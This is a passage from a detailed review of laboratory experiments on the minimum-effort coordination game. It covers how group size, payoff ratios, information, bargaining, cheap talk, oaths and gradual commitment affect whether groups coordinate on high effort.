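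Three of these eight groups coordinated on 7, the highest effort level, during rounds 13 to 24. Another held a minimum of 3 towards the end, and the remaining four quickly approached 1.

Some of the successful groups slipped later. In one, a single student dropped to 5 in the last round. In another, after a dozen rounds of perfect coordination, one student began to cut their effort in round 25, and all but two of the others followed. A good precedent therefore does not always sustain itself. The approaching end of the game may have contributed, although it gives nobody a reason to choose less than the minimum they expect.

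Three of these groups succeeded where none of the earlier five had, but the design does not separate the possible reasons. In the first round, 64% of participants chose 7, twice the share among the 1990 students in Texas, though these groups were only about half as large. Participants also had more time and could see which members, identified only by letter, were holding the group back. Fuller information had made little difference in 1990, and Riedl and colleagues describe the later evidence that it helps as not robust.

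They also ran three groups of 24, the largest they knew of in laboratory studies of the game. In the first round, 44% of the 72 students chose 7. About five students (7%) chose 1, including at least one in each group. The minimum was 1 in every group in all 30 rounds, so that was the only result the students heard.

From round 13, at least 90% of the choices were 1 or 2, and from round 16 no more than 4% were 7. The groups never earned more than 52.5% of what they could have earned together. If everyone had chosen 1 from the start, they would have earned 54%.

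Together with Weber's five groups of twelve and the seven sessions of 1990, this makes fifteen groups of twelve or more, in Europe and the United States. None kept its minimum above 1. The evidence on groups of four to nine is much less settled, and researchers disagree about whether it matters who the players are in these smaller groups.

### The dispute over Copenhagen

In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) reported that groups in standard experiments in Copenhagen frequently reached the efficient equilibrium, even with six members. None of the ten groups of six in Weber's table had been at 7. Engelmann and Normann compared their results with those from experiments of the same design in other countries and concluded that the failures elsewhere depended partly on the participants. Their own experiment also supported this conclusion, since groups with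 a larger share of Danish members had higher minimums. Riedl and colleagues describe the Copenhagen results for groups of nine as mixed.

Groups in a later experiment at the same university did much worse. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in the *Online Appendix for "Do We All Coordinate in the Long Run?"*, give the final minimums of 78 groups of four. In 55 groups (71%) the minimum was 1, in seven it was 7, and in the other 16 it was somewhere in between. On size alone, these groups should have done better than the groups of six that had often succeeded.

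The two experiments were not identical, however. The table gives the main differences that Gärtner and colleagues list.

| | Copenhagen, 2006 | Copenhagen, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 170 | 312 |
| Group size | 4, 6 or 9 | 4 |
| Groups per treatment | 4 to 8 | 17 to 21 |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 or 50 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 2 | 1.5 |
| Results shown to players | Minimum, or all choices | Minimum only |
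| Highest payoff per round | €1.74 | €0.60 or €0.12 |

The benefit-cost ratio is the most obvious possible explanation. The 2013 experimenters lowered it deliberately because, after the earlier success in Copenhagen, they thought their groups might find the usual game too easy. At a ratio of 1.5, when everyone raises their effort by one step, each player's net gain is only half the cost of that step.

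With a ratio of 2, a member of a group of six should prefer 7 to 1 only if they think each of the others will choose 7 with a probability of at least 87%. The threshold is also 87% for a group of four with a ratio of 1.5. By this measure, the game was about as hard for the groups of four in 2013 as for the groups of six in 2006, but the groups of four did worse. The lower ratio can explain why they did worse than other groups of four would have done, but it does not obviously explain the whole gap.

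The ratio might still matter because it affects how quickly a player can recover the loss from holding out at 7. After one round of holding out, a player needs one successful round to recover the loss at a ratio of 2, and two at a ratio of 1.5. The slower recovery could discourage people in a ten-round game, but it should matter less to groups with 50 rounds. In the 2013 experiment, however, those groups did no better than the groups with ten.

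Gärtner and colleagues report that in the early rounds some players chose more than the last minimum, but the share who did so fell quickly as more players matched it. Very few went below it. The groups of four therefore failed differently from the large groups of 1990, at least five of which reached 1 only because someone kept choosing below the last minimum. In the groups of four, the minimum was usually low early on, and the players above it lowered their choices to match.

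The 2013 experiment partly supports the earlier finding on nationality. Danish participants again made higher first choices than the others. But groups with more Danes did not end up with higher minimums, and the difference in first choices largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for traits such as trust, patience and altruism, on which the Danish participants scored higher. The only group characteristic that clearly predicted the final minimum was the average score on a short test of the ability to reject a tempting wrong answer. If that result holds up, something other than being Danish itself probably helped the students in 2006.

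Small samples may also explain some of the disagreement. The 2006 experiment had four to eight groups per treatment, so two or three groups starting well by chance would noticeably change a treatment's success rate. The 2013 experiment had many more groups, but they were all the same size and had the same benefit-cost ratio, so it cannot show how the same students would have done in the original game.

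Differences between populations are still plausible, and they would not have to be large. Suppose that each member of a population chooses 7 with the same probability, and that everyone knows it. With the 1990 payoffs, 7 is a better choice than 1 in groups of up to four if that probability is 80%, and in groups of up to seven if it is 90%. A fairly modest difference in how far people trust each other would be enough to turn failure into success at the group sizes for which the Copenhagen experiments gave conflicting results.

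It would do much less for large groups. The Maastricht students, in groups of 24, were more optimistic at first than the Texas students, in groups of about fifteen. 44% of the Maastricht students chose 7, compared with 31% of the Texas students, even though they faced the same payoff table and had more people to rely on. But for 7 to be a better choice than 1 in a group of 24, each member would have to be about 97% likely to choose 7, and the Maastricht students were far less likely than that to do so.

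## Experiments that change payoffs, length of play and information

Most groups in the earlier experiments played about ten rounds with a benefit-cost ratio of 2 and learned the group minimum after each round. Economists have since varied these rules to find out which ones cause effort to fall.

### Cheaper effort

Goeree and Holt varied the cost of effort. Students at the University of Virginia played in sessions of ten and changed partners at random in each of ten rounds. Each student chose an effort between 110 and 170, with fractions allowed, and earned one cent for every unit of the lower effort in the pair. Each unit of a student's own effort cost 0.25 cents in three sessions and 0.75 cents in three others. The benefit-cost ratio was 4 at the lower cost and about 1.33 at the higher, but the equilibria were the same.

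Average effort started near 140, the middle of the range, at both costs. The averages had separated by the fifth round, and in the last three rounds they were 159 in the low-cost sessions and 126 in the high-cost sessions. By then every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it.

The same doubts about a partner led to opposite results because the belief threshold depends on the cost of effort. An extra unit of effort is worth choosing if the chance that the partner has chosen more is at least 25% when effort is cheap, or at least 75% when it is expensive. A student whose choice is in the middle of a scattered set faces a chance of about 50%, which is a reason to raise effort when it is cheap and lower it when it is expensive.

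The averages moved only part of the way to 170 or 110. In two extra sessions of twenty rounds, they stopped moving outwards after the sixth or seventh round. The logit equilibrium predicts this kind of intermediate result. With the amount of noise Goeree and Holt estimated from the first six sessions, it predicted final averages of 154 and 126.

They then used the same estimate to predict the behaviour of groups of three, with one session at a cost of half a cent and another at a tenth of a cent. The expensive session ended close to the predicted 129. The cheap one was predicted to end at about 154, but the students reached 170 and stayed there after the seventh round. One of the earlier expensive sessions had ended at 112, well below the other two, after an unusually poor start. The logit equilibrium correctly predicts that effort falls as its cost rises, but it does not account for a group's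 history.

The low-cost session also bears on the sharp drop in success between pairs and groups of three in Weber's table. Weber's groups played with a benefit-cost ratio of about 2. At a ratio of 10, three people who changed partners every round had no difficulty, so a group of three is not in itself too large to coordinate. Goeree and Holt did not test larger groups, which would need a higher ratio according to the potential function.

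The cost of effort also mattered when they paid groups of three by the middle effort instead of the lowest. Final average efforts were 157 at a cost of 0.1, 136 and 138 in two sessions at 0.4, and 113 at 0.6. The groups of nine that stuck to their starting median in 1991 faced a penalty that grew with the square of each player's distance from the median, which may partly explain why they hardly moved.

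### Raising the reward and cutting it again

Coordination is harder to improve in a group that has already fallen to low effort, because its members have seen each other fail. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper described the game to groups of four as work in a company, with a bonus that depended on the lowest effort in the group. The bonus was small at first, and the groups typically settled at an inefficient effort level. Raising the bonus improved coordination, but large increases helped no more than small ones.

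This result is unexpected given the belief threshold, which implies that the larger reward should rescue more groups. Suppose a step of effort costs 10 cents and each of four players gets a reward of 12 cents when the minimum rises by a step. To choose the highest effort over the lowest, a player has to think that each of the others is at least 94% likely to choose the highest effort too. Raising the reward to 16 cents lowers that figure to 85%, and raising it to 28 cents lowers it to 71%.

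One explanation is that the increase mainly gives players an occasion to try coordinating again. All four learn at the same moment that conditions have improved, and each can guess that the others see this as a good time to try. Announcing even a small increase can do this, as long as it's enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

When Brandts and Cooper later reduced the bonus, groups that had reached a higher effort level mostly stayed there. That fits Crawford's model, in which a precedent can last, better than it fits the logit equilibrium. The students in Texas had returned to low effort after their rounds of free effort, but their groups were about four times as large and had only seen each other make choices that cost nothing.

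Charging people to play can also help, although a fee leaves the difference between any two choices unchanged. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer in which players paid a fixed fee and then coordinated on the efficient equilibrium. With a 90-cent fee on the 1990 payoff table, a player who chooses 1 is certain to lose 20 cents, and one who chooses 2 is certain to lose at least 10. If players expect each other to avoid certain losses, they can rule out both numbers. Weber's subtraction of 40 cents had no such effect, perhaps because a player who chose 1 still made 30 cents.

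### Competition between groups

In *The Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) set pairs of seven-person groups against each other. The group with the higher minimum received the payoffs in the 1990 table, and the other group received nothing. If the groups tied, everyone received half the payoff in the table.

Competition between groups increases the loss from lowering effort and reduces the loss from raising it alone. Suppose two groups are tied at 4, so each member gets 50 cents. A member who drops to 3 makes the group lose and gets nothing, a loss of 50 cents compared with 10 cents in the ordinary game. A member who moves up to 5 alone gets 45 cents, a loss of 5 cents instead of 10. If the whole group moves up to 5, it wins and each member gets $1.10.

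Players in competing groups chose higher efforts than players in groups that did not compete. Telling a group what minimum another group had reached did not have the same effect, so the prize seems to have mattered more than the comparison. But the players did not necessarily gain from their extra effort. Two groups tied at 7 would earn 65 cents a head, less than the 70 cents they would earn in the ordinary game when everyone chooses the lowest effort.

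### More rounds and smaller stakes

Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart reported in 1998 that groups of eight did much better when they played more rounds. They divided the same total amount of money among 10, 30 or 90 rounds. One of six groups reached the efficient equilibrium with 10 rounds, three of six with 30, and five of six with 90.

A longer game gives players more time to profit from a successful attempt to raise the minimum. If a player keeps choosing 7 for three rounds while the others catch up, those rounds take up 30% of a ten-round game but only about 3% of a 90-round game. However, in this design each round of the longest game was also worth only a ninth as much as a round of the shortest. Players may have experimented because little was at stake in any one round, which is the explanation Weber favoured.

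Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe separated the effect of the number of rounds from the effect of the stakes in *Do We All Coordinate in the Long Run?*. In their 2013 experiment in Copenhagen, most groups of four ended up at the lowest effort. The groups played either 10 or 50 rounds, with either standard stakes or stakes five times as high, so the 10-round game with high stakes involved the same total sum as the 50-round game with standard stakes.

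Neither playing more rounds nor raising the stakes helped. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds ended at 7, compared with four of the 40 that played 50. Four of the 36 groups with low stakes ended at 7, compared with three of the 42 with high stakes. Players changed their choices more often in the long games with low stakes, as Weber's explanation would suggest, but this did not raise the minimum. Gärtner and colleagues calculated that an experiment of this size would have had a 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Berninghaus and Ehrhart found between 10 and 30 rounds.

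First choices were similar in the two experiments, so the difference arose afterwards. In the 1998 experiment, players at the group minimum often moved up, especially in the longer games. In Copenhagen, players above the minimum usually came down. Berninghaus and Ehrhart's players could revise a choice before time ran out, and if they did nothing, the computer repeated their last choice. This default would have kept some players at high numbers, but it should also have kept others at the minimum. The experiments also differed in group size and benefit-cost ratio, though the smaller groups in Copenhagen should have found it easier to coordinate on high numbers.

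Chance may account for part of the earlier result, which rests on six groups at each length. If length made no difference, and six of the twelve groups in the 10-round and 90-round games were going to succeed anyway, there would be about a 4% chance of at least five of those six being in the longer game. That is suggestive, but the later experiment had several times as many groups and found no effect. More rounds and smaller stakes therefore don't reliably lead players to raise their effort.

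The Copenhagen results also help test whether Brandts and Cooper's bonus worked by giving players a fresh start. When the experimenters announced more rounds, players raised their effort even if their group had not changed, but effort fell back within a few rounds. An announcement alone can evidently prompt players to try again, but the attempts that lasted came with a better ratio of benefit to cost, which the Copenhagen groups never received.

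### Seeing what the others are doing

In the usual game, players learn that someone chose a low effort only after they have paid for a high one. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) let some players see the others' choices during the round. Each round lasted 60 seconds. Everyone started at an effort of 1 and could change it as often as they liked, but only their effort at the end counted.

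Thirty groups of six students stayed together for ten rounds. In ten groups, each player could watch the other five. In another ten, each player could watch two neighbours in a circle. In the remaining ten, players chose without seeing anyone. After each round, players in all thirty groups saw every member's final choice. The benefit-cost ratio was 2.5.

| What players saw during the round | Groups that reached 7 | Average minimum, rounds 6–10 | Average earnings, ten rounds |
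|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 of 10 | 3.3 | $8.59 |
| Two neighbours | 4 of 10 | 4.0 | $10.00 |
| All five others | 8 of 10 | 5.7 | $12.37 |

A player who can watch the whole group can try a high effort at no cost, because there is time to lower it again. In one group, five members had chosen an effort of 7 within 11 seconds of the first round starting, while the sixth stayed at 1. After about 20 seconds, many of the others began to lower their effort. The same happened in the second and third rounds. In the fourth, the sixth member moved up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group finished at 7 in every round from then on.

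In both groups that failed even though everyone could see everyone, the cause seems to have been a single member who cut their effort shortly before time ran out. A player who dropped from 7 to 1 while the others stayed at 7 lost 90 cents.

Players who could see only their neighbours faced an extra problem, which Deck and Nikiforakis call information uncertainty. A neighbour at 7 might be there because the people further round the circle were also at 7, or might be trying to coax one of them up from 1. In one group, all six members had reached 7 in the fourth round when, with three seconds left, one of them cut their effort. Both neighbours reacted, then the neighbours' neighbours, and by the end of the round four of the six had gone from 7 to 1. The player on the far side of the circle did not have time to respond. In the second half of the experiment, eight of the ten groups whose members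 saw only their neighbours had at least one such late cut, compared with two of the ten groups whose members saw everyone.

The neighbour groups wasted less effort over the ten rounds than the groups that saw nobody. But their higher average earnings could easily have been due to chance, and their minimums were not reliably higher.

Half of the groups that could not see each other's choices during the round still reached 7, whereas none of the ten groups of six in Weber's table had done so by the fifth round. The slightly better ratio may have helped, since it lowers the required confidence in each of the other five players from 87% to 83%. These groups also saw every member's choice after each round, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Deck and Nikiforakis cite two experiments in which it reduced coordination failure (Berninghaus and Ehrhart; Brandts and Cooper) and two in which it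 did not (Devetag; the original 1990 experiment). Devetag and Ortmann suspect that it helps mainly in small groups. That would make sense, since a player who sees one person out of four holding back may hope to persuade that person by example, but has less reason to hope when several out of fifteen are holding back.

### When the group must still divide what it earns

In all these games, a fixed rule converts the group minimum into pay. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) examines what happens when group members have to divide the proceeds themselves. Students at Maastricht University, in groups of five, each received 60 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The lowest contribution, multiplied by ten, became a common fund. In the control version, the fund was split equally, which gives the usual game with a benefit-cost ratio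 of 2. In the other versions, a randomly chosen member proposed a division, which took effect if at least three of the five voted for it. Otherwise, the computer drew a proposer again.

This could have made coordination harder, because a member who contributed a lot now risked being cheated of a fair share as well as being let down by the group's lowest contributor. The students also changed groups after every game, so nobody could build a reputation.

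| How the group divided the fund | Average contribution | Tokens received per extra token contributed | Share of possible earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 17 | 0.44 | 43% |
| By vote, contributions visible | 38 | 1.75 | 60% |
| By vote, contributions visible, 150 tokens added to the fund | 41 | 1.86 | 65% |
| By vote, contributions hidden | 18 | 0.62 | 48% |

Contributions in the first game were similar across versions, between 31 and 38 tokens. They then fell steadily under the equal split and under bargaining when nobody could see who had contributed what. In both of these versions, the students earned less than they would have by contributing nothing, which would have given them 50% of the possible total. Contributions did not decline under bargaining when they were visible. The students apparently had not foreseen that bargaining would help, and learned it from the divisions that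 groups approved.

Those divisions changed the incentives of the game. Suppose all five members contribute 40 tokens, creating a fund of 400, and divide it in proportion to contributions. Each receives 80. A member who contributes 41 instead leaves the fund unchanged but receives about 81.6, gaining about 1.6 tokens for the extra token contributed. Under the equal split, that extra token would have been wasted. With exactly proportional division, the only equilibria in which everyone contributes the same amount are at 0 and 60. The students' divisions were only roughly proportional, but they still made a larger contribution profitable.

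Proposers who had contributed at least the group's median offered others about 1.8 tokens for each token contributed, while those below the median offered about 1.3 and tried to keep more for themselves. In another version, members could endorse each other as proposers, and more endorsements gave a member a better chance of being chosen. High contributors received more endorsements on average, but contributions rose in only three of the six sessions and fell in the other three. Contributions tended to end higher in sessions where endorsements had followed contributions more closely. When the rules instead gave high contributors a better chance of proposing, contributions rose above the level reached with equal chances.

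### Is coordination failure the exception?

Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the experiments published up to 2006 and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They were disputing the view, summed up by Camerer in 2003, that "Coordination failure is common". They based their conclusion on the many changes to the original design that improve coordination. Besides changes to cost, rewards, fees and information, they list smaller groups, fixed partners, communication and a finer range of choices. When players could choose among 101 effort levels instead of seven, they tended to try higher levels.

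They also cite an experiment in which students played 75 two-player stag hunts. The payoffs and the labels on the choices changed every round, so players could not just repeat what had worked before. By the last ten rounds, about 90% of choices were the efficient ones, even in games where a simple weighing of risks favoured the safe choice. Players who have to think through each game anew may find it easier to agree on a principle, such as choosing what is best for everyone, than players who keep getting the same disappointing result.

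The survey refutes the idea that people are generally unable to coordinate, but its list of remedies doesn't show how often groups fail. Researchers choose treatments they hope will work, and Devetag and Ortmann concentrated on published or forthcoming studies. They admit that they couldn't measure the effect of each change across studies because few researchers had changed only one thing at a time. One remedy on their list, a longer game with smaller stakes, has since failed a much larger test.

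Their stronger argument is that most of the remedies make the laboratory more like ordinary life, where people talk, watch each other and meet again, and that a silent group told only its minimum is the artificial case. But ordinary life usually provides these conditions only in part. Deck and Nikiforakis point out that people are more likely to see what some of their colleagues do than what all of them do, and seeing only some did not help. Bargaining over the proceeds worked only when everyone could see what each member had contributed.

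Group size also limits the argument, because most of these remedies were tried on groups of two to eight. If fifteen people play with a benefit-cost ratio of 8, four times the 1990 ratio, each still has to be about 86% sure that each other member will choose 7 before 7 is a better choice than 1. Members of a group of six need almost the same confidence at the original ratio, and most of the groups of six in Weber's table failed.

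Devetag and Ortmann themselves note that hardly anyone had tried to match the payoffs in these experiments to those in a real organisation or market. Without such comparisons, nobody can say whether coordination failure is the exception outside the laboratory.

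## Experiments with communication and binding promises

Devetag and Ortmann list communication among the remedies for coordination failure, but hardly any of the groups described so far could communicate. In the simplest form of communication, each player announces an intended effort before choosing one. This announcement is cheap talk, much like a safety pledge that nobody can enforce.

### Why a free promise might be worth believing

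In a minimum-effort game, unlike in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player who promises high effort does best to keep the promise if the others believe it. *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007) calls such a promise self-committing.

Promises can still fail. Players can ignore all messages, and if everyone expects everyone else to ignore them, nobody has a reason to do otherwise. All seven equilibria therefore remain when players can communicate. To predict what the others will do, players now have to judge whether the others meant what they said and whether they believed what they heard.

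The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more specific objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his example, Alice and Bob each choose between a risky action and a safe one. They get 9 each if both take the risk and 7 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose Alice has decided to play safe. She gets 8 if Bob takes the risk and 7 if he doesn't, so she wants him to take it and will promise to take it herself. If she has decided to take the risk, she will make the same promise, so Bob learns nothing from it. The promise is not self-signalling, because Alice wants Bob to believe it whether or not it is true.

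How far this objection applies depends on the payoffs. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), one of the first experiments on the subject, Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross used a game that looks similar to Aumann's example. The table compares one player's payoffs in Aumann's example, in their game, and in a two-player minimum-effort game with the 1990 payoffs, where the risky action is choosing 7 and the safe one is choosing 1.

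| What happens | Aumann's example | Cooper and colleagues | Minimum-effort pair (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the risk | 9 | 1,000 | 130 |
| Only you take the risk | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the other takes the risk | 8 | 800 | 70 |
| Both play safe | 7 | 800 | 70 |

In Aumann's example, a player who plays safe gains when the other takes the risk. But in the minimum-effort game, someone who plans to choose 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do, so they gain nothing by tricking them.

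The objection partly applies to players who plan to choose a number between 1 and 7. A player who chooses 4 earns $1.00 if everyone else chooses at least 4, but only 40 cents if somebody chooses 1. As Blume and Ortmann point out, such a player would be willing to announce 7 if that would lead the others to choose higher numbers. A promise of 7 may therefore come from someone who intends to choose 4. The objection would apply fully to a game in which a careless player profited from other people's care.

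### Messages between pairs

Gary Charness tested Aumann's objection in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), using pairs of players whose payoffs had the same structure as Aumann's example. One player in each pair sent a message about what they would do. Some senders wrote the message before choosing an action, while others secretly chose first. The receiver sees the same thing either way, but Aumann's argument is most convincing when the sender has already decided. Pairs usually reached the efficient outcome when the message came first, but messages worked less well when the action came first.

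In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Clark, Kay and Sefton varied the payoffs instead. Talk moved pairs towards the efficient outcome, but it helped less when a player stood to gain from the other's risky choice whatever that player chose. They concluded that Aumann was right to call such agreements fragile. The two experiments differ in how much talk helped, but their results are compatible, because a motive to mislead weakens a promise without making it useless. This may be because many people dislike lying or speak before they have decided what to do.

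Cooper and colleagues used payoffs that gave players no such motive, but a player in their game should take the risk only if they are at least 80% sure that the other will, compared with 50% for a pair with the 1990 payoffs. Players also changed partners, so they could not build trust with one person. Without messages, coordination failure was widespread.

When one player in each pair could send a message, results improved but remained mixed. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2015) reports that 65% of outcomes over eleven rounds were efficient. According to Devetag and Ortmann, coordination failure disappeared when both players sent messages.

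A second message helps because a lone speaker still has to guess whether the listener believed them. A sender who says "I will take the risk" and keeps the promise loses everything if the listener plays safe. If both have said it, each has also heard the other's intention. Blume and Ortmann make the related point that the riskier the efficient equilibrium is, the more reassurance a message has to give both the listener and the speaker.

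### Groups of nine that announced their plans

Blume and Ortmann tested whether this would work in larger groups. At the University of Pittsburgh, twelve groups of nine played eight rounds with the 1990 payoff table. Four groups played without sending messages. In the other eight, every player began each round by sending a number from 1 to 7 to indicate their planned effort. A screen then showed how many players had sent each number, but not who had sent it. After choosing their efforts, the players learned the group minimum and their own earnings, but not the distribution of choices.

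In the last round, most members chose 7 in six of the eight groups that sent messages and in none of the four silent groups. With so few silent groups, a result this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time if messages made no difference. The comparison is more convincing than that 6% alone would make it, however, because silent groups of this size had regularly failed to coordinate in other experiments.

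The group minimum could be below 7 even when a majority chose 7. Members all earned the maximum of $10.40 in only one of the eight groups, since this required all nine to choose 7 in every round. Average earnings across the eight groups were about $7.60, compared with about $4.40 in the silent groups. Everyone would have earned $5.60 if all had chosen 1 in every round.

About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round with or without messages, far more than in Texas in 1990. In three of the four silent groups, however, one person chose 1 in the first round, and the others quickly lowered their choices. Messages made a difference later, when groups had to respond to a low minimum. A player who then sees eight or nine announcements of 7 knows that most of the group at least says it is willing to try again. Blume and Ortmann suggest that players used the messages to negotiate from round to round.

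Of the players who announced 7 in the first round, 86.2% then chose it. That rate is high for promises with no penalty for breaking them, but low for a group of nine. If each of the other eight players independently kept a promise of 7 with that probability, all eight would do so only about 30% of the time. With the 1990 payoffs, 7 is the best choice only if that chance is at least 50%, which requires each promise to be about 92% reliable. Some groups still succeeded, partly because not every player required that much confidence at the start, and later rounds gave them better evidence.

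In the two groups that did not end with most players at 7, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. Others announced 1 and chose 1, perhaps because they did not want to mislead people whose earnings could suffer. After the first two rounds, more than 30% of the players in these groups changed their message from each round to the next. One group fell to the lowest effort, and the other ended with eight of its nine members at 4 or 5.

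Communication can also increase losses when coordination fails, because people who believe a false promise pay for effort that earns them nothing. In one of the groups that sent messages, average earnings were $3.90, less than in any of the groups without messages, and one member earned $2.00 over the eight rounds.

Blume and Ortmann also ran groups of nine whose payoffs depended on the median choice, which provides another check on Aumann's objection. In that game, a player who chooses 4 earns $1.05 if the median is 5 but only 85 cents if it is 7, so she has no reason to push the others up to 7 with a false promise. An announcement of 7 should therefore be more believable than in the minimum-effort game. Yet 81% of those who announced 7 in the first round then chose it, a slightly smaller share than in the minimum-effort game. At the end, most members chose 7 in seven of the eight median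 groups with messages, compared with two of the eight without. The players came from a different college, so the small difference in promise-keeping means little, but these results don't suggest that the objection matters much for groups of this kind.

### Conversation

Blume and Ortmann's players could send only a number, so their experiment didn't test whether a richer language would help. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reports an experiment in which four people could chat before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition makes that game more like a coordination game, because players can agree to cooperate for as long as everyone else does. In the main version, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, so cheating once could greatly reduce a player's later earnings.

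The players first played ten of these repeated games without chat and almost never cooperated. They then played ten more with a chat before each, and almost always cooperated. When the chance of another round was only 50%, chat failed because it could not make up for the weak incentive to cooperate. At that probability, the future gains from cooperation only just matched the immediate gain from cheating, so a player with even a slight doubt about the others would do better to cheat.

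### Advice that everyone knows everyone has heard

Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher studied messages from earlier players in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009). Groups of eight played the minimum-effort game, and each member then left written advice for a successor in the next group. Advisers received a share of their successors' earnings, so they had good reason to give useful advice.

The researchers expected later groups to learn from earlier ones and climb to 7. Groups reached this efficient outcome when the experimenter read the advice aloud to the whole room, so that everybody knew everyone else had heard it. They did not reach it when each player read only their own predecessor's advice, or when each player was shown the advice from the whole previous group.

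The belief threshold explains why reading aloud could matter so much. A player who privately reads "choose 7" and finds it persuasive cannot see what the other seven players have read. With the 1990 payoffs, choosing 7 rather than 1 still requires the player to think that each of them is about 91% likely to choose 7. If all eight hear the same words together and react alike, the player only needs to think that the others are 50% likely to choose 7, the same threshold as in a pair.

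Handing everyone the same sheet of paper should in principle have a similar effect to reading it aloud, but a player who reads it alone may doubt that the others have read it, or that they realise everyone else has. A player who hears it read aloud in a room with seven other people has less reason to doubt either.

### Making a message cost something

Charging for promises might make them more credible than free ones, since people who do not mean what they say should be less willing to pay. Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli tested this in *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap* with pairs of players who did not know each other's incentives. Some players always did better by choosing the low action, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Others wanted to match their partner and did best if both chose the high action. Each player could signal an intention to choose high, either free or for a fee.

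Players sent fewer messages when they had to pay for them, and they coordinated on the high action more often when messages were free. The fee may have made each message more informative, but it also kept people who would have cooperated from sending one. A player who receives no message cannot tell whether the partner intends to cheat or did not want to pay.

When people bid for the right to play a game, their payment can signal how they expect it to go. Blume and Ortmann describe a 1993 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which people bid before each round for the right to play the median game. The winners coordinated on the efficient equilibrium, where everyone chooses 7. A player can earn $1.30 there but at most $1.20 at any lower equilibrium, so if the price reaches $1.25, anyone who expects a lower equilibrium would lose money by paying. Each player can therefore infer from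 the price that the others are optimistic too. When players can instead choose whether to pay a fee to send a message, silence is ambiguous, but this problem doesn't arise in the auction because everyone who plays has paid.

Jacquemet and colleagues tried to make promises more binding without using financial incentives. Before entering the laboratory, each participant went alone into a separate room, where a staff member asked them to sign a form headed "solemn oath", promising to tell the truth. They were free to refuse, and their pay did not depend on signing. The idea came from social psychology research suggesting that people try to act consistently with commitments they have made freely.

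The participants then played ten rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. One player, the receiver, could take 9.75 for certain or rely on the other, the sender. If the receiver relied on the sender, the receiver got 10 and the sender 5 when the sender cooperated, and they got 3 and 4.75 when the sender did not. If the receiver took the safe option, the sender got 3 either way. Before either player chose, the sender could send a message saying whether they would cooperate. Relying on the sender was worthwhile only if the receiver was more than 96% sure of cooperation. In a minimum-effort group of twenty with the 1990 payoffs, each member has to be about that sure of every other member, so coordination was hard for a game with only two players.

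In earlier experiments with the same payoffs and no messages, receivers chose the safe action about half the time. Their caution was reasonable, because senders failed to cooperate about 20% of the time. In the new experiment, efficient outcomes were about 50% more frequent when participants had signed the oath than with messages alone. Senders told the truth and cooperated more often, and receivers trusted them more.

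About 20% of outcomes were still inefficient. Jacquemet and colleagues found that receivers behaved similarly to people who had played the same game against a computer programmed to cooperate. They therefore attribute the remaining failures to people not choosing what paid them best, rather than to doubts about the sender. Better promises cannot prevent these failures, and one person who chooses this way is enough to lower everyone's payoff in a minimum-effort group.

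### Promises that gradually become binding

In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) changed the minimum-effort game so that players communicate and commit at the same time. Players post the effort they intend to make and can revise it, but they gradually become bound to what they have posted. In theory, the only outcome of this game is that everyone chooses the highest effort.

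The reasoning comes from the theory of revision games, which Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) analyse. Each player posts an action that everyone can see. Chances to revise it arrive at random moments, separately for each player, and the actions posted at a fixed deadline take effect. Early on, a posted action is only an announcement, because the player will probably get many more chances to change it. It becomes more likely to be final as the deadline approaches.

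In another example, Alice and Bob choose between 1 and 7 with the 1990 payoffs. Both have posted 1, and each gets a chance to revise every five seconds on average.

If Alice has posted 7 and Bob gets a chance to revise, he should post 7 too. Both will then earn $1.30, the most the game can pay, and neither has a reason to lower their effort.

One step earlier, when Alice gets a chance and both are still at 1, she knows that if she posts 7, Bob will follow as soon as he gets a chance. With 20 seconds left, the probability that he will get at least one is about 98%. Even if Alice could never take her 7 back, she could expect to earn about $1.28 by posting it, compared with 70 cents if both stayed at 1. Moving up is worth the risk as long as Bob has at least an even chance of being able to respond, which is true until about three and a half seconds before the deadline.

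Bob can see Alice's 7 and knows that it may well be final, so she no longer has to guess how much he trusts her. Her remaining doubt is mostly about whether he will get a turn before the deadline, and allowing more time can make that doubt arbitrarily small.

Calcagno and colleagues prove that, in two-player games where the same outcome is best for both players, that outcome is the only equilibrium of the revision game. Similar backward reasoning helps explain the prediction for larger groups. If everyone else is at 7, the last player still at 1 will move up. The second-last player can foresee this and will also move up if enough time remains, and the same reasoning extends back to the first player. This takes longer with more players. If each player gets a chance to move every five seconds on average, the other fourteen players in a group of fifteen will all have had at least one chance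 within 20 seconds about 77% of the time, and within 30 seconds about 97% of the time.

In the experiment, gradual commitment significantly increased players' payoffs. It also led to more efficient results than several forms of non-binding communication that Avoyan and Ramos tried in the same game. Non-binding communication was already known to help, so it was a harder benchmark to beat than no communication.

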